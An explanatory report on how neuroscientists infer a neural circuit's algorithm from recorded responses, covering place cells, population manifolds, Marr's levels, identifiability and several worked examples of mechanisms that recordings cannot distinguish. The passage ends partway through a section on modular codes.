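# Inferring a Brain Circuit's Algorithm from Recorded Neural Responses

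## From recorded responses to an algorithm: the problem and its terms

Neuroscientists can record the activity of single neurons in a living animal and find out what each neuron responds to. It is harder to infer from those responses what computation the circuit performs, because many circuits could produce the same recordings. This problem belongs to computational neuroscience, which treats the brain as a system for processing information. People who study artificial neural networks now face a version of it.

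A well-known case comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) recorded from 23 rats on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, with a curtain on three sides. They obtained 76 units, a unit being the activity that an experimenter attributes to one neuron. Eight units fired only, or mostly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. Of the rest, 21 followed movements such as sniffing or walking, 14 followed arousal or attention, two seemed to depend on what the rat expected, and 31 had no interpretable response. Even the clearest of the eight fired only if the rat faced the right way while an experimenter held the rat by the back and shoulder, and the unit stopped firing when the lights went off.

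O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed, from just these eight units, that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of space. They also sketched how the map might work. Cells for the rat's present orientation, together with a signal that the rat is moving or about to move, would activate the cells for its next orientation. This proposal describes both an algorithm and wiring, but they had not measured any wiring. Their basic observation held up. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells, and according to *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, a typical one has one or two regions of high firing, called place fields, which usually stay in the same place as long as the surroundings don't change. But a list of place fields doesn't show how the circuit makes the cells fire there or what it does with their firing.

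### Firing rates and tuning curves

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that look much alike, so most analyses use only when and how often they occur. An electrode picks up spikes from several nearby cells at once. Experimenters usually filter out the slow part of the voltage, mark each threshold crossing as a candidate spike, and group the spikes by waveform shape, presuming that each group comes from one neuron (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026, *The geometry of cognition*). They then smooth each neuron's spikes over a short window to get its firing rate, and average that rate over repeated trials.

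A tuning curve is a neuron's average firing rate as a function of some variable $x$, such as the animal's position or the direction of a moving stimulus. For a place cell the calculation is simple. The experimenter divides the floor into small squares, counts the spikes that occurred while the rat was in each square, and divides by the time it spent there. Thirty spikes in ten seconds makes three spikes per second. Modellers often idealise the result as a smooth bump,

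$$f_n(x) = r_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\alpha_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the preferred position of neuron $n$, $\sigma$ is the width of its field and $r_{\max}$ is its highest rate.

The experimenter chose $x$, but the circuit may use a different variable. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* recounts that place cells often keep firing at a fixed distance from one or more walls when experimenters stretch or deform an enclosure, so "distance from the wall" may describe those cells better than "position". The curve also depends on how the cell is tested. A place cell typically has a single field in arenas up to about a metre on each side and several in larger ones, according to *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*. Because the curve is an average, it also leaves out the timing of individual spikes and any differences between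 trials.

### The population as a point in space

Outside the sensory areas, tuning curves are often untidy. Many neurons respond to several things at once, or change what they respond to in the course of a trial, which is one reason Bayones and colleagues give for looking at many neurons together. The standard device is a space with one axis per neuron. With three neurons, their three firing rates at a given moment are the coordinates of a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. With $N$ neurons the point is a vector

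$$r(t) = [r_1(t), r_2(t), \dots, r_N(t)]$$

in an $N$-dimensional space, and as the animal behaves the point traces a path.

The path usually covers only a small part of the space. Suppose that a hundred place cells respond only to a rat's position on a flat floor. Two numbers specify the position and therefore all hundred firing rates, so apart from noise every point falls on a two-dimensional sheet inside the hundred-dimensional space. The activity then has an intrinsic dimension of two. Estimates from real recordings are somewhat higher. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* reports about three dimensions for CA1, a region of the hippocampus, and about five for the neighbouring subiculum, based on populations of dozens of neurons recorded from rats in a T-shaped maze. The estimates come from measuring how fast the number of nearby points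 grows with distance, since it grows in proportion to the distance on a line and to its square on a sheet.

Such a sheet can be flat or curved, but the most common tool, principal component analysis, fits a flat space to the cloud of points by finding perpendicular axes and ranking them by how much of the variance each captures. Bayones and colleagues use "subspace" for what such a method returns and "manifold" for the set of states the circuit actually occupies, curved or not. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, proved that the subspace can need far more dimensions than the manifold has. If neurons have bump-shaped tuning to $D$ independent variables, the activity has intrinsic dimension $D$, but the number of flat dimensions needed to hold 80 percent of its variance grows exponentially with $D$ and can reach many thousands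 even when $D$ is small.

Low dimension is also weak evidence about mechanism. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that networks with random connections match the dimensionality seen in real populations. A sheet of points is a good record of which variables the activity follows, but it doesn't show the steps by which the circuit got from one point to the next.

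### Algorithm and implementation

The vocabulary for those steps comes largely from the vision scientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr complained that neurophysiologists had learned much about single neurons but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". His remedy was to separate levels of description, of which there were four in the 1976 paper and three in the version that became standard. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the steps it uses to solve the problem and the format in which it holds the data. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

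Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves and can be computed in several ways. Someone with a digital computer would use the fast Fourier transform, a series of additions and multiplications, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use optics to compute the transform in parallel.

The same separation applies to the rat. Its problem is to know where it is. One algorithm compares the present view with remembered views and picks the place whose remembered view matches best. Another, path integration, starts from a known position and adds up the rat's movements. Either could produce the right answer on the platform, and a brain could implement either with many different arrangements of cells.

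*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions. In it, an algorithm is a set of steps that solves a problem by manipulating data in a particular format, and understanding an implementation means understanding how and why neurons and their connections behave as they do. The paper adds a distinction that Marr's scheme lacks, between physical details that only serve whatever algorithm is running, such as the chemical treatment of silicon in a computer, and those that rule out some algorithms, such as a limited memory. If the brain has details of the second kind, knowing them narrows the choice of algorithm, and measurements of neurons provide evidence about the algorithm as well as the hardware.

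### Networks as explicit mechanisms

Testing a proposed mechanism requires writing it down, and most proposals in this literature are artificial neural networks. Each unit's activity level stands for a firing rate, and the connection weights stand for synapses. These networks leave out ion channels and dendrites, and usually individual spikes.

In a feedforward network, activity passes in one direction from input to output. With one hidden layer the equations are

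$$h = \phi(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{y} = Vh + c.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ the activity of the hidden units and $\hat{y}$ the output. The matrices $W$ and $V$ hold the connection weights, and $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. The function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$. A unit's activity is then zero when its total input is negative and equal to that input otherwise, so, like a firing rate, it is never negative.

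A recurrent network (RNN) also feeds its own previous state back in:

$$h_t = \phi(W_{\text{rec}}\,h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\,x_t + b), \qquad \hat{y}_t = Vh_t + c.$$

The term $W_{\text{rec}}\,h_{t-1}$ gives the network a memory. If $x_t$ is the rat's velocity, $h_t$ can carry a running estimate of its position, as path integration requires. Modellers who care about timing often write the network in continuous time, $\tau\,\dot{h} = -h + \phi(W_{\text{rec}}h + W_{\text{in}}x + b)$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly the units react.

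Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. The modeller defines a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network does with weights and offsets $\theta$, for example the average squared difference between its output and the desired output. Gradient descent then repeats a small correction,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In a recurrent network the gradient has to include the effect of each weight on all later time steps. Many modellers also add a penalty on large weights or high activity, partly as a stand-in for the energy that synapses and spikes cost a real brain.

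The loss determines the kind of model. Training a network to give the correct answers to a task produces a task-trained network, while training it to reproduce recorded neural activity produces a data-fitted model. Any likeness between a task-trained network and the brain is a finding, because the network was not trained to have it, whereas a data-fitted model resembles the recorded activity because it was trained to.

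### What a network learns and how it learns it

Gradient descent is a learning rule, an algorithm for changing a network's weights. The learned algorithm, by contrast, is what the network does with its input once the weights have settled. The same learning rule can produce either a network that matches views or one that integrates movement, depending on the task and the architecture, and different rules may well produce the same learned algorithm.

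Marr's levels apply both to the procedure that trains a network and to the trained network, so the two are easy to confuse. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a Deep Q-Network, a system that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Hamrick and Mohamed had earlier placed the network's training procedure at the algorithmic level. Applying the levels to the trained network is less straightforward. Without some interpretation of what its internal activity represents, we can only call the sequence of matrix multiplications the algorithm, which is accurate but explains very little. Knowing every equation and weight is therefore not enough to know the algorithm in Marr's sense.

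The question here is which algorithm the circuit has learned. Whittington and Dorrell likewise set synaptic learning rules aside, which is part of what makes task-trained networks usable as models of the brain. They regard exact backpropagation, the standard method of computing the gradient, as implausible in real neurons because synapses seem to learn from local information. But a network trained with backpropagation could still have reached the same solution as the animal.

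### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to calculate or simulate the responses $R = F(m)$ that a given mechanism $m$ would produce, where a mechanism is a circuit with its connections, cell properties and inputs. This may take a lot of computing, but it has a definite answer. The inverse problem is to find the mechanism that produced a set of recorded responses $R$. It may have more than one answer, because $F$ can map many different mechanisms to the same responses.

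In one candidate circuit for the place cell, the cell receives feedforward visual input and fires when the view matches a stored one. In another, a recurrent circuit integrates the rat's movements, and the cell fires when the running estimate of position reaches a certain value. On a lit platform the two can yield exactly the same tuning curve, and recording for longer would only measure that curve more precisely. Turning off the lights is more informative. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's clearest unit fell silent in the dark, as the visual account predicts. But *A hybrid biological neural network model for solving problems in cognitive planning* states that place cells can also stay active when an animal is deprived of all sensory input, and attributes their firing to a mixture of outside cues and internal dynamics. The real circuit therefore probably combines visual matching with movement integration.

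This difficulty extends beyond place cells. *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (2026) notes that even in detailed models of one neuron, different combinations of parameters can produce similar voltage traces. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes the same problem at a much coarser scale, in models used to infer the state of cortical circuits from electrical signals at the scalp.

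A mechanism is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from differences that the investigator has declared harmless, such as the order in which the neurons are numbered. Two circuits with different synaptic strengths may both integrate movement, in which case the recordings could be enough to identify the algorithm but not the implementation. Investigators can narrow the set of candidates that fit either by adding a new kind of data, as the dark test does, or by adding assumptions that exclude some candidates from the start. If those added assumptions are wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

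Researchers disagree about how far assumptions can take us. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few biological facts, chiefly that firing rates cannot be negative and that energy is scarce, narrow the possibilities so much that the tuning of single neurons can reveal the algorithm. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) consider tuning a poor guide. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, they found units resembling place cells in object-recognition networks, even untrained ones, and could still decode position after excluding those units.

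This report begins with what a set of recordings cannot determine, however well they are analysed, and then presents the case for reading the algorithm from the tuning of single neurons. Where tuning is not enough, researchers build candidate models. They train networks on the animal's task, study how they work, check how much of the match to the brain came from the modeller's own choices, and score the similarity that remains. They can also fit a mechanism directly to the recordings, or try to infer the goals and inference rules behind the activity. Candidates that survive these tests may still predict different results from silencing a neuron or tracing a connection, and those experiments can separate them. The report ends with artificial networks, because there an investigator can record and change every unit, and so find out how much of the difficulty was due to missing data.

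## Working out what the recordings cannot decide

Recordings on a lit platform can't show whether a place cell matches views or adds up movements. If experimenters work out before recording which mechanisms their experiment could never distinguish, they can plan a different test.

### When two mechanisms are equivalent

An experiment $E$ consists of a task or a set of stimuli, a choice of what to record, and whatever summary the experimenter makes of the recordings. Neurons respond differently from trial to trial, so a mechanism $m$ gives a probability distribution over the possible data $D$, written $P_E(D \mid m)$. Two mechanisms are equivalent for the experiment if they give the same distribution:

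$$m_1 \sim_E m_2 \quad\text{if}\quad P_E(D \mid m_1) = P_E(D \mid m_2) \ \text{ for all } D.$$

All the mechanisms that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. With enough trials the experimenter can learn which class contains the real circuit, but no number of trials can pick out one member of the class. (Real experiments also end before the distribution is known exactly, so two mechanisms with slightly different distributions may look alike too. More trials do help with that.)

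A mechanism is identifiable within a given set of candidates if its class contains only itself and harmless variants. Often it is enough to identify one property of the mechanism. A property $q(m)$, such as whether the circuit uses the animal's movements, is identifiable if $q(m_1) = q(m_2)$ whenever $m_1 \sim_E m_2$. After a second experiment, two mechanisms share a class only if they are equivalent under both experiments, so the second experiment helps if it splits an existing class.

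Theorists call a proof that some problem has a unique answer an identifiability result. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, ask two things of a well-posed problem: the assumptions about how the data arose must be true, and the proposed procedure must recover the factors that really generated the data. Their example is a table of data $Y$ that is the product of two unknown matrices, a mixing matrix $M$ and a table of sources $S$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

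$$Y = MS = (MQ)(Q^{-1}S),$$

so $MQ$ and $Q^{-1}S$ fit the data exactly as well as $M$ and $S$. Without a further constraint the question "what are the sources?" has no single answer. Several of the equivalences below have the same form.

### Different steps to the same output

Two models of how animals see motion have the same output although they compute it differently. Reichardt and colleagues proposed the older one in the late 1950s, while studying how insects turn in response to moving patterns. Its detector takes signals from two neighbouring points in the image, delays the signal from the first and multiplies the two. If something moves from the first point to the second in about the time of the delay, both signals arrive together and the product is large. A mirror-image unit does the same for the opposite direction, and the detector subtracts one product from the other.

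The motion-energy model (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) instead detects motion as a slant on a plot of position against time, where a moving object leaves a slanted streak. The model adds filtered signals together to make filters that prefer one slant. It then squares the outputs of two such filters, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the squares. The sum, called motion energy, doesn't depend on whether the object is light or dark. Finally, the model subtracts the energy for one direction from the energy for the other.

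Both models can start from the same four signals. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the signals from the first point after a fast and a slow filter, and $b$ and $b'$ the corresponding signals from the second point. The Reichardt output is $ab' - a'b$. The two motion energies are

$$E_1 = (a+b')^2 + (a'-b)^2, \qquad E_2 = (a-b')^2 + (a'+b)^2.$$

In the difference all the squared terms cancel, which leaves

$$E_1 - E_2 = 4(ab' - a'b).$$

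Suppose that at some moment $a=2$, $a'=1$, $b=1$ and $b'=3$. The Reichardt detector computes the products 6 and 1 and outputs 5. The energy model computes 25 and 5 and outputs 20, four times as much. This factor of four holds at every moment and for every stimulus, so an experimenter who records only the output, in units of unknown size, cannot tell which model produced it. The intermediate signals differ by more than a scale factor. $E_1$ and $E_2$ each respond to one direction of motion. With the filters that Adelson and Bergen use, the products $ab'$ and $a'b$ don't separate the directions, because each is a difference between rightward and leftward signals.

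Adelson and Bergen point out that the equivalence fails when the slanted filters combine three or more of the simpler ones. A threshold partway through the computation also breaks it, because the order of the steps then affects the result. People can detect leftward and rightward motion independently when the motion is barely visible, which is easier to explain with a model that has a separate signal for each direction. For clearly visible stimuli, Adelson and Bergen expected that experiments on the output could not distinguish the models in most situations.

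Recording from an intermediate stage can distinguish the Reichardt model from the motion energy model. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats while 16 adjacent bars on a screen changed brightness at random every 16 milliseconds. From the spikes, they estimated each cell's response to a single bar and how far its response to a pair of bars differed from the sum of its responses to each. The Reichardt model predicts that this difference, plotted against the distance and time between the bars, forms a checkerboard of facilitation and suppression. Instead, they found a slanted ridge of facilitation with suppression on both sides. Only one stage in the two models, the energy for a single direction, produces both this pattern and the cells' responses to single bars.

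The evidence comes from five direction-selective cells, and the energy model does not fit them perfectly. One cell's response lacked a component that pure squaring should produce. The cells also responded over a wider area than one energy unit covers, so Emerson and colleagues inferred that the cell they modelled pools at least four such units. Still, the cat's cortex seems to contain a signal that the Reichardt model doesn't have at any stage.

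### Changing coordinates in a linear system

The two motion models are different algorithms that happen to agree. In a linear system it is possible to write down a whole family of circuits that agree, by a recipe. Let $x_t$ be the activity of the units at time $t$, $u_t$ the input and $y_t$ the output, with

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t.$$

The matrix $A$ holds the connections among the units, $B$ the input weights and $C$ the readout weights. Now take any invertible matrix $T$ and define new activities $z_t = Tx_t$. Substituting $x_t = T^{-1}z_t$ gives

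$$z_{t+1} = (TAT^{-1})z_t + (TB)u_t, \qquad y_t = (CT^{-1})z_t.$$

The circuit with matrices $(TAT^{-1},\, TB,\, CT^{-1})$ therefore has the same output as $(A, B, C)$ for every input, provided that both start from rest. Here is a case with two units:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

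Multiplying out gives the second circuit:

$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & -0.4\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad TB = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad CT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each circuit receives a single pulse of size 1. In the first circuit, the activities of the two units are $(1, 1)$, then $(0.9, 0.5)$, then $(0.81, 0.25)$. The output is their sum, which is 2, then 1.4, then 1.06. In the second circuit, the activities are $(2, 1)$, then $(1.4, 0.5)$, then $(1.06, 0.25)$. The output is the activity of the first unit alone, which is also 2, then 1.4, then 1.06. The outputs agree at every later step too.

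These circuits are wired differently. The first has two unconnected units that both drive the output, one with a slow decay and one with a fast decay. In the second, one unit inhibits the other, and only the inhibited unit drives the output. No experiment limited to the input and output can show whether the inhibitory connection exists. Some properties can still be identified, such as the decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, which are the eigenvalues of the connection matrix and stay the same for every choice of $T$.

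Recording each unit separately removes the ambiguity, since the first unit's activity is 1, 0.9, 0.81 in one circuit and 2, 1.4, 1.06 in the other. The ambiguity returns if the experimenter can record only unknown mixtures of units. A similar problem arises when an analyst replaces the neurons with a few principal components and fits a matrix $A$ to those. Its entries describe how the components influence one another, and a negative entry need not correspond to any inhibitory synapse. Nonlinear units narrow the family of equivalent circuits. If every unit passes its input through a ReLU, most choices of $T$ no longer produce an equivalent circuit, because the rectification acts on each unit separately. Renumbering the units still does, and so does multiplying a unit's activity by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

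### Rotating a population code

Suppose next that the experimenter does record every neuron and wants to know why the neurons have the tuning they have. Take two neurons in a rat. Neuron 1 fires ten spikes per second when the rat is in the east half of a box, and neuron 2 fires ten spikes per second when a lamp is on. This is a modular code, meaning that each neuron follows one variable. Rotating it by 45 degrees replaces the rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ by $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$:

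| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Rotated neuron 1 | Rotated neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East, lamp off | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| West, lamp on | 0 | 10 | −7.1 | 7.1 |
| East, lamp on | 10 | 10 | 0 | 14.1 |

Both rotated neurons respond to the rat's position and to the lamp, so the code is now mixed. The representational similarity matrix, which holds the dot product between the population's responses to each pair of conditions, hasn't changed. With the conditions in the order of the table, it is

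$$K = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&100&0&100\\0&0&100&100\\0&100&100&200\end{pmatrix}$$

for both codes. In the rotated code, for example, "east, lamp off" and "west, lamp on" have the dot product $7.1 \times (-7.1) + 7.1 \times 7.1 = 0$, as before. This holds for any number of neurons. If $H$ is the table of responses, with one column per condition, and $R$ is a rotation, then $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix and

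$$(RH)^\top(RH) = H^\top R^\top R H = H^\top H.$$

A linear readout also works equally well on both codes when there is no noise. To report whether the rat is in the east, a downstream neuron could weight the original pair by $w = (0.1, 0)$, which gives 1 in the east and 0 in the west. For the rotated pair, the weights $Rw = (0.071, 0.071)$ give the same four answers. If each neuron has independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the rotation doesn't change the noise distribution, so the best linear readout is equally accurate on both codes. If the noise grows with the firing rate, the accuracy can differ. The rotation preserves the sum of the squared readout weights and the sum of the squared firing rates, so if energy use depends only on these sums, it is the same for both codes.

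An analyst can tell the two codes apart from single-neuron recordings, but not from the similarity matrix or a linear decoder's accuracy alone. The more serious problem is inferring function from tuning. If rotating the code changes neither task performance nor energy cost, a theory built from them doesn't predict any particular tuning curves, so the observed tuning curves aren't evidence for it. Dorrell and colleagues accept that single neurons would then be a poor guide to what a population does. Their solution starts from the fact that firing rates can't be negative, which rules out the −7.1 in the table.

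### The same function with a different similarity matrix

A rotation preserves the similarity matrix, which might suggest that the matrix at least is a safe guide to function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that it often isn't. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity,

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $h = W_1x$ is the hidden activity. Such a network can only compute a linear map, but it has the advantage that its solutions can be written out in full. For any invertible $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, while the similarity matrix goes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top Q H$. Unless $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection, the new matrix is usually different. In the example of the rat, multiplying neuron 1 by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten would give a similarity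 matrix that almost ignores the lamp, with no effect on behaviour.

Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. To show how much these solutions can differ, they found one for a task of placing items in a hierarchy in which the hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix of that activity is highly structured, but its structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

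A penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, removes most of this freedom. A network with one hidden unit shows why. If the task requires $w_2w_1 = 4$, then $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ both solve it, but the sums of squares are 17 and 8. The smallest possible sum is 8, and the only other solution that attains it is $(-2, -2)$. The penalty thus fixes the size of the hidden response and leaves its sign open. With many units the corresponding problem is to minimise $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ among all optimal solutions, where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Let $U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the best linear map from input to output, which writes that map as a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. Braun and colleagues proved that the minimal solutions are

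$$W_1 = R\sqrt{\Sigma}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{\Sigma}\,R^\top,$$

where $R$ has orthonormal columns and is otherwise arbitrary. The stretch is shared equally between the two layers, as in the one-unit case. The similarity matrix for the inputs $X$ becomes $X^\top V\Sigma V^\top X$, which no longer contains $R$ and is therefore unique. The tuning of the individual units still depends on $R$, so the rotation problem remains.

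The unique solution depends on the penalty. In the hierarchy task, the similarity matrix reflects only the hierarchy if the network minimises hidden activity and readout weights, but also reflects the statistics of the input if it minimises both sets of weights. Two networks trained under these different penalties would therefore match imperfectly even if they computed exactly the same function. In simulations, how well linear regression predicted one network's hidden activity from another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

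Whether a brain satisfies any such minimum is an empirical question, but Braun and colleagues offer one reason why it might. When they added suitably scaled noise to the weights, the expected error was smallest for exactly those solutions that minimise hidden activity and readout weights. Real synapses fluctuate, so a brain may be under pressure to find such solutions. This is a reason to assume that a brain satisfies the minimum, but it doesn't confirm that it does. When they added noise to the inputs instead, the expected error depended only on the product $W_2W_1$, so robustness to input noise puts no further constraint on the hidden layer. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain it further either.

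The proofs cover only linear networks. To test a nonlinear one, the team trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it so that its hidden responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while every predicted label in the training set stayed the same. They also changed the similarity matrix without changing the network's output at all, for example by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Several of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when the weights were noisy, which agrees with the linear theory.

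### Similar activity from different parameters

In the cases so far, one circuit can be transformed exactly into another. Biological models more often show a looser equivalence, in which many parameter settings produce activity that an experimenter would accept as the same. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how loose it can be in a small circuit of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. All its chemical synapses are inhibitory. The first group is the pacemaker, and the other two fire as they rebound from its inhibition.

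Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the second cell (LP) and six of the third (PY), all of which behaved like real cells in isolation. Seven synapses connected the three cells. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, from zero up to a strength that practically clamps the receiving cell. That makes

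$$5 \times 5 \times 6 \times 5^4 \times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits, and they simulated every one. In 4,047,375 of them, or 20 percent, the three cells fired in the right order. For a stricter test they used recordings from 99 lobsters to set a normal range for 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. All 15 measures fell within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent. Every one of the 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among these, and all but one of the synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum.

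Prinz and colleagues tried a stricter test, because the normal range drawn from 99 animals is fairly wide and might have made the circuits look more alike than they were. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, collected the circuits that differed from it by less than 10 percent on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and most synapses still varied over their whole range.

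Even so, the rhythm determines some properties of the circuit. Only 0.1 percent of the accepted circuits had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that ran to 100, and this synapse is weak in the real animal too. The fast, medium and slow groups used different pacemaker models, so the period gives some information about the pacemaker. Nearly every synapse could have any strength in some accepted circuit, but 98 percent of the combinations failed, so a change in one parameter usually has to be offset by a change in another.

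The number of accepted models measures how much the rhythm leaves undetermined, which doesn't necessarily mean that real lobsters differ as much, though Prinz and colleagues suggested they might. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits have such disparate parameters. Further requirements would probably shrink the set of models. For example, the real circuit has to keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators change its cells and synapses, and Prinz and colleagues didn't test their models for that. Models with the same rhythm also differ in how well they withstand changes. A later study began with 100 such models and stated its finding in its title, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

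Measuring the parameters directly can also narrow the set, provided the measurements come from the same animal. Averages across animals can combine values that neither occur together nor work together. Goaillard (2009) therefore measured several properties of cells and synapses in each preparation of the crab's pyloric circuit and examined how they varied with the circuit's activity. Experimenters can also test one cell under more conditions. Wang, Rudi and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal parameter spaces of a complex multi-channel neuron model*, searched for all the settings of nine parameters that reproduce the bursts of a simulated neuron. To constrain the settings further, they required a match at five levels of injected current at once.

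### Similar tuning with different outgoing connections

A neuron's tuning, even when measured perfectly, can also mislead about what the neuron is for. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle, and they are usually thought to detect the edges of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out how strongly a surface curves, and in which direction, from the gradual shading in an image. The 2,000 training images showed smoothly curved surfaces lit from various directions and contained no sharp boundaries. Yet after training, most of the 27 hidden units had elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions at a particular angle, so a physiologist who tested them with bars of light would have taken them for edge detectors.

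Their role became clear from their outgoing weights. Some units mainly affected the outputs that represent the direction of greatest curvature, and others the outputs that separate convex from concave surfaces. Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, which is the region and pattern of input that drives the unit.

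In a feedforward network with $h = \phi(Wx + b)$ and $\hat{y} = Vh + c$, the response of hidden unit $n$ to a stimulus depends on row $n$ of $W$ and on its offset $b_n$. The unit's contribution to the output also depends on column $n$ of $V$, which does not affect its tuning curve. An experiment that records only $h$ therefore cannot distinguish one possible $V$ from another, however many stimuli it uses.

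Lehky and Sejnowski established only that edge-like tuning is compatible with computing shape from shading, not that the visual cortex computes it. The same cells could well both detect edges and help compute shape. Interpreting a cell by its outgoing weights, as they proposed, is also easier in a model than in a brain. They could do it because they had chosen what each output unit represents, whereas in the cortex the neurons receiving the cell's output need interpreting too.

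The table sets out what each equivalence hides and what would remove it.

| Equivalence | What stays hidden | Measurement or assumption that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Different steps, same output | The intermediate steps of the algorithm | Recording an intermediate stage, or using stimuli near threshold |
| Change of coordinates in a linear system | Which units connect to which, and which drive the output | Recording each unit separately instead of unknown mixtures |
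| Rotation of a population code | Whether the neurons are modular or mixed | Recording single neurons shows which code is present. Explaining it takes an assumption that rotation violates, such as non-negative firing rates |
| Same function, different representation | The similarity matrix of the hidden activity | Recording the hidden activity, or assuming minimal weights or minimal activity; tuning remains free up to rotation |
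| Similar activity, different parameters | The strengths of synapses and membrane currents | Measuring several parameters in the same animal, or requiring a match under more conditions |
| Same tuning, different role | What later stages use the neuron's activity for | Tracing outgoing connections and finding out what the receiving neurons do |

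## Reading the algorithm from single-neuron tuning

Whittington and Dorrell argue that the physical limitations of neurons may leave a circuit only one good set of tuning curves for its task. If instead nothing in a brain favoured one rotation of a population code over another, an experimenter could infer little about the algorithm from measured tuning curves.

### Symmetries and the costs that break them

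A symmetry is a change to a network that leaves its outputs the same. A constraint breaks the symmetry if the changed network needs more resources or is physically impossible.

Doubling a neuron's firing rate and halving its outgoing weights changes the scale of its response but not the output. Spikes and strong synapses both use energy, so one combination of rate and weights uses the least, just as the penalty on large weights fixed the size of the hidden response in the network with one hidden unit.

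A penalty based on squared firing rates is the same for every rotation, but Whittington and Dorrell point out that other energy penalties can differ. If the penalty is the sum of the rates, it is 10 for the pair of rates (10, 0) and 14.1 for the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (7.1, 7.1). Their main argument about rotation is that firing rates cannot be negative, and most rotations of a typical code would require some negative rates. This argument doesn't depend on the exact penalty.

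That leaves permutation, exchanging two neurons along with all their connections. It matters only if neurons differ in some way besides their tuning, for example in location. Long axons take up space and use energy, so neurons that need to communicate should be close together. Whittington and Dorrell cite network models in which penalizing wiring length produces maps like those in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells prefer similar stimuli. Genetic cell types also break the symmetry, since an inhibitory neuron cannot simply replace an excitatory one.

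### Why the joint range of two variables matters

Two neurons have to encode two variables, $x$ and $y$, which are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Both variables are sometimes negative, so each neuron needs a constant offset just large enough to keep its rate at or above zero. The modular code is

$$z_1 = x + 1, \qquad z_2 = y + 1.$$

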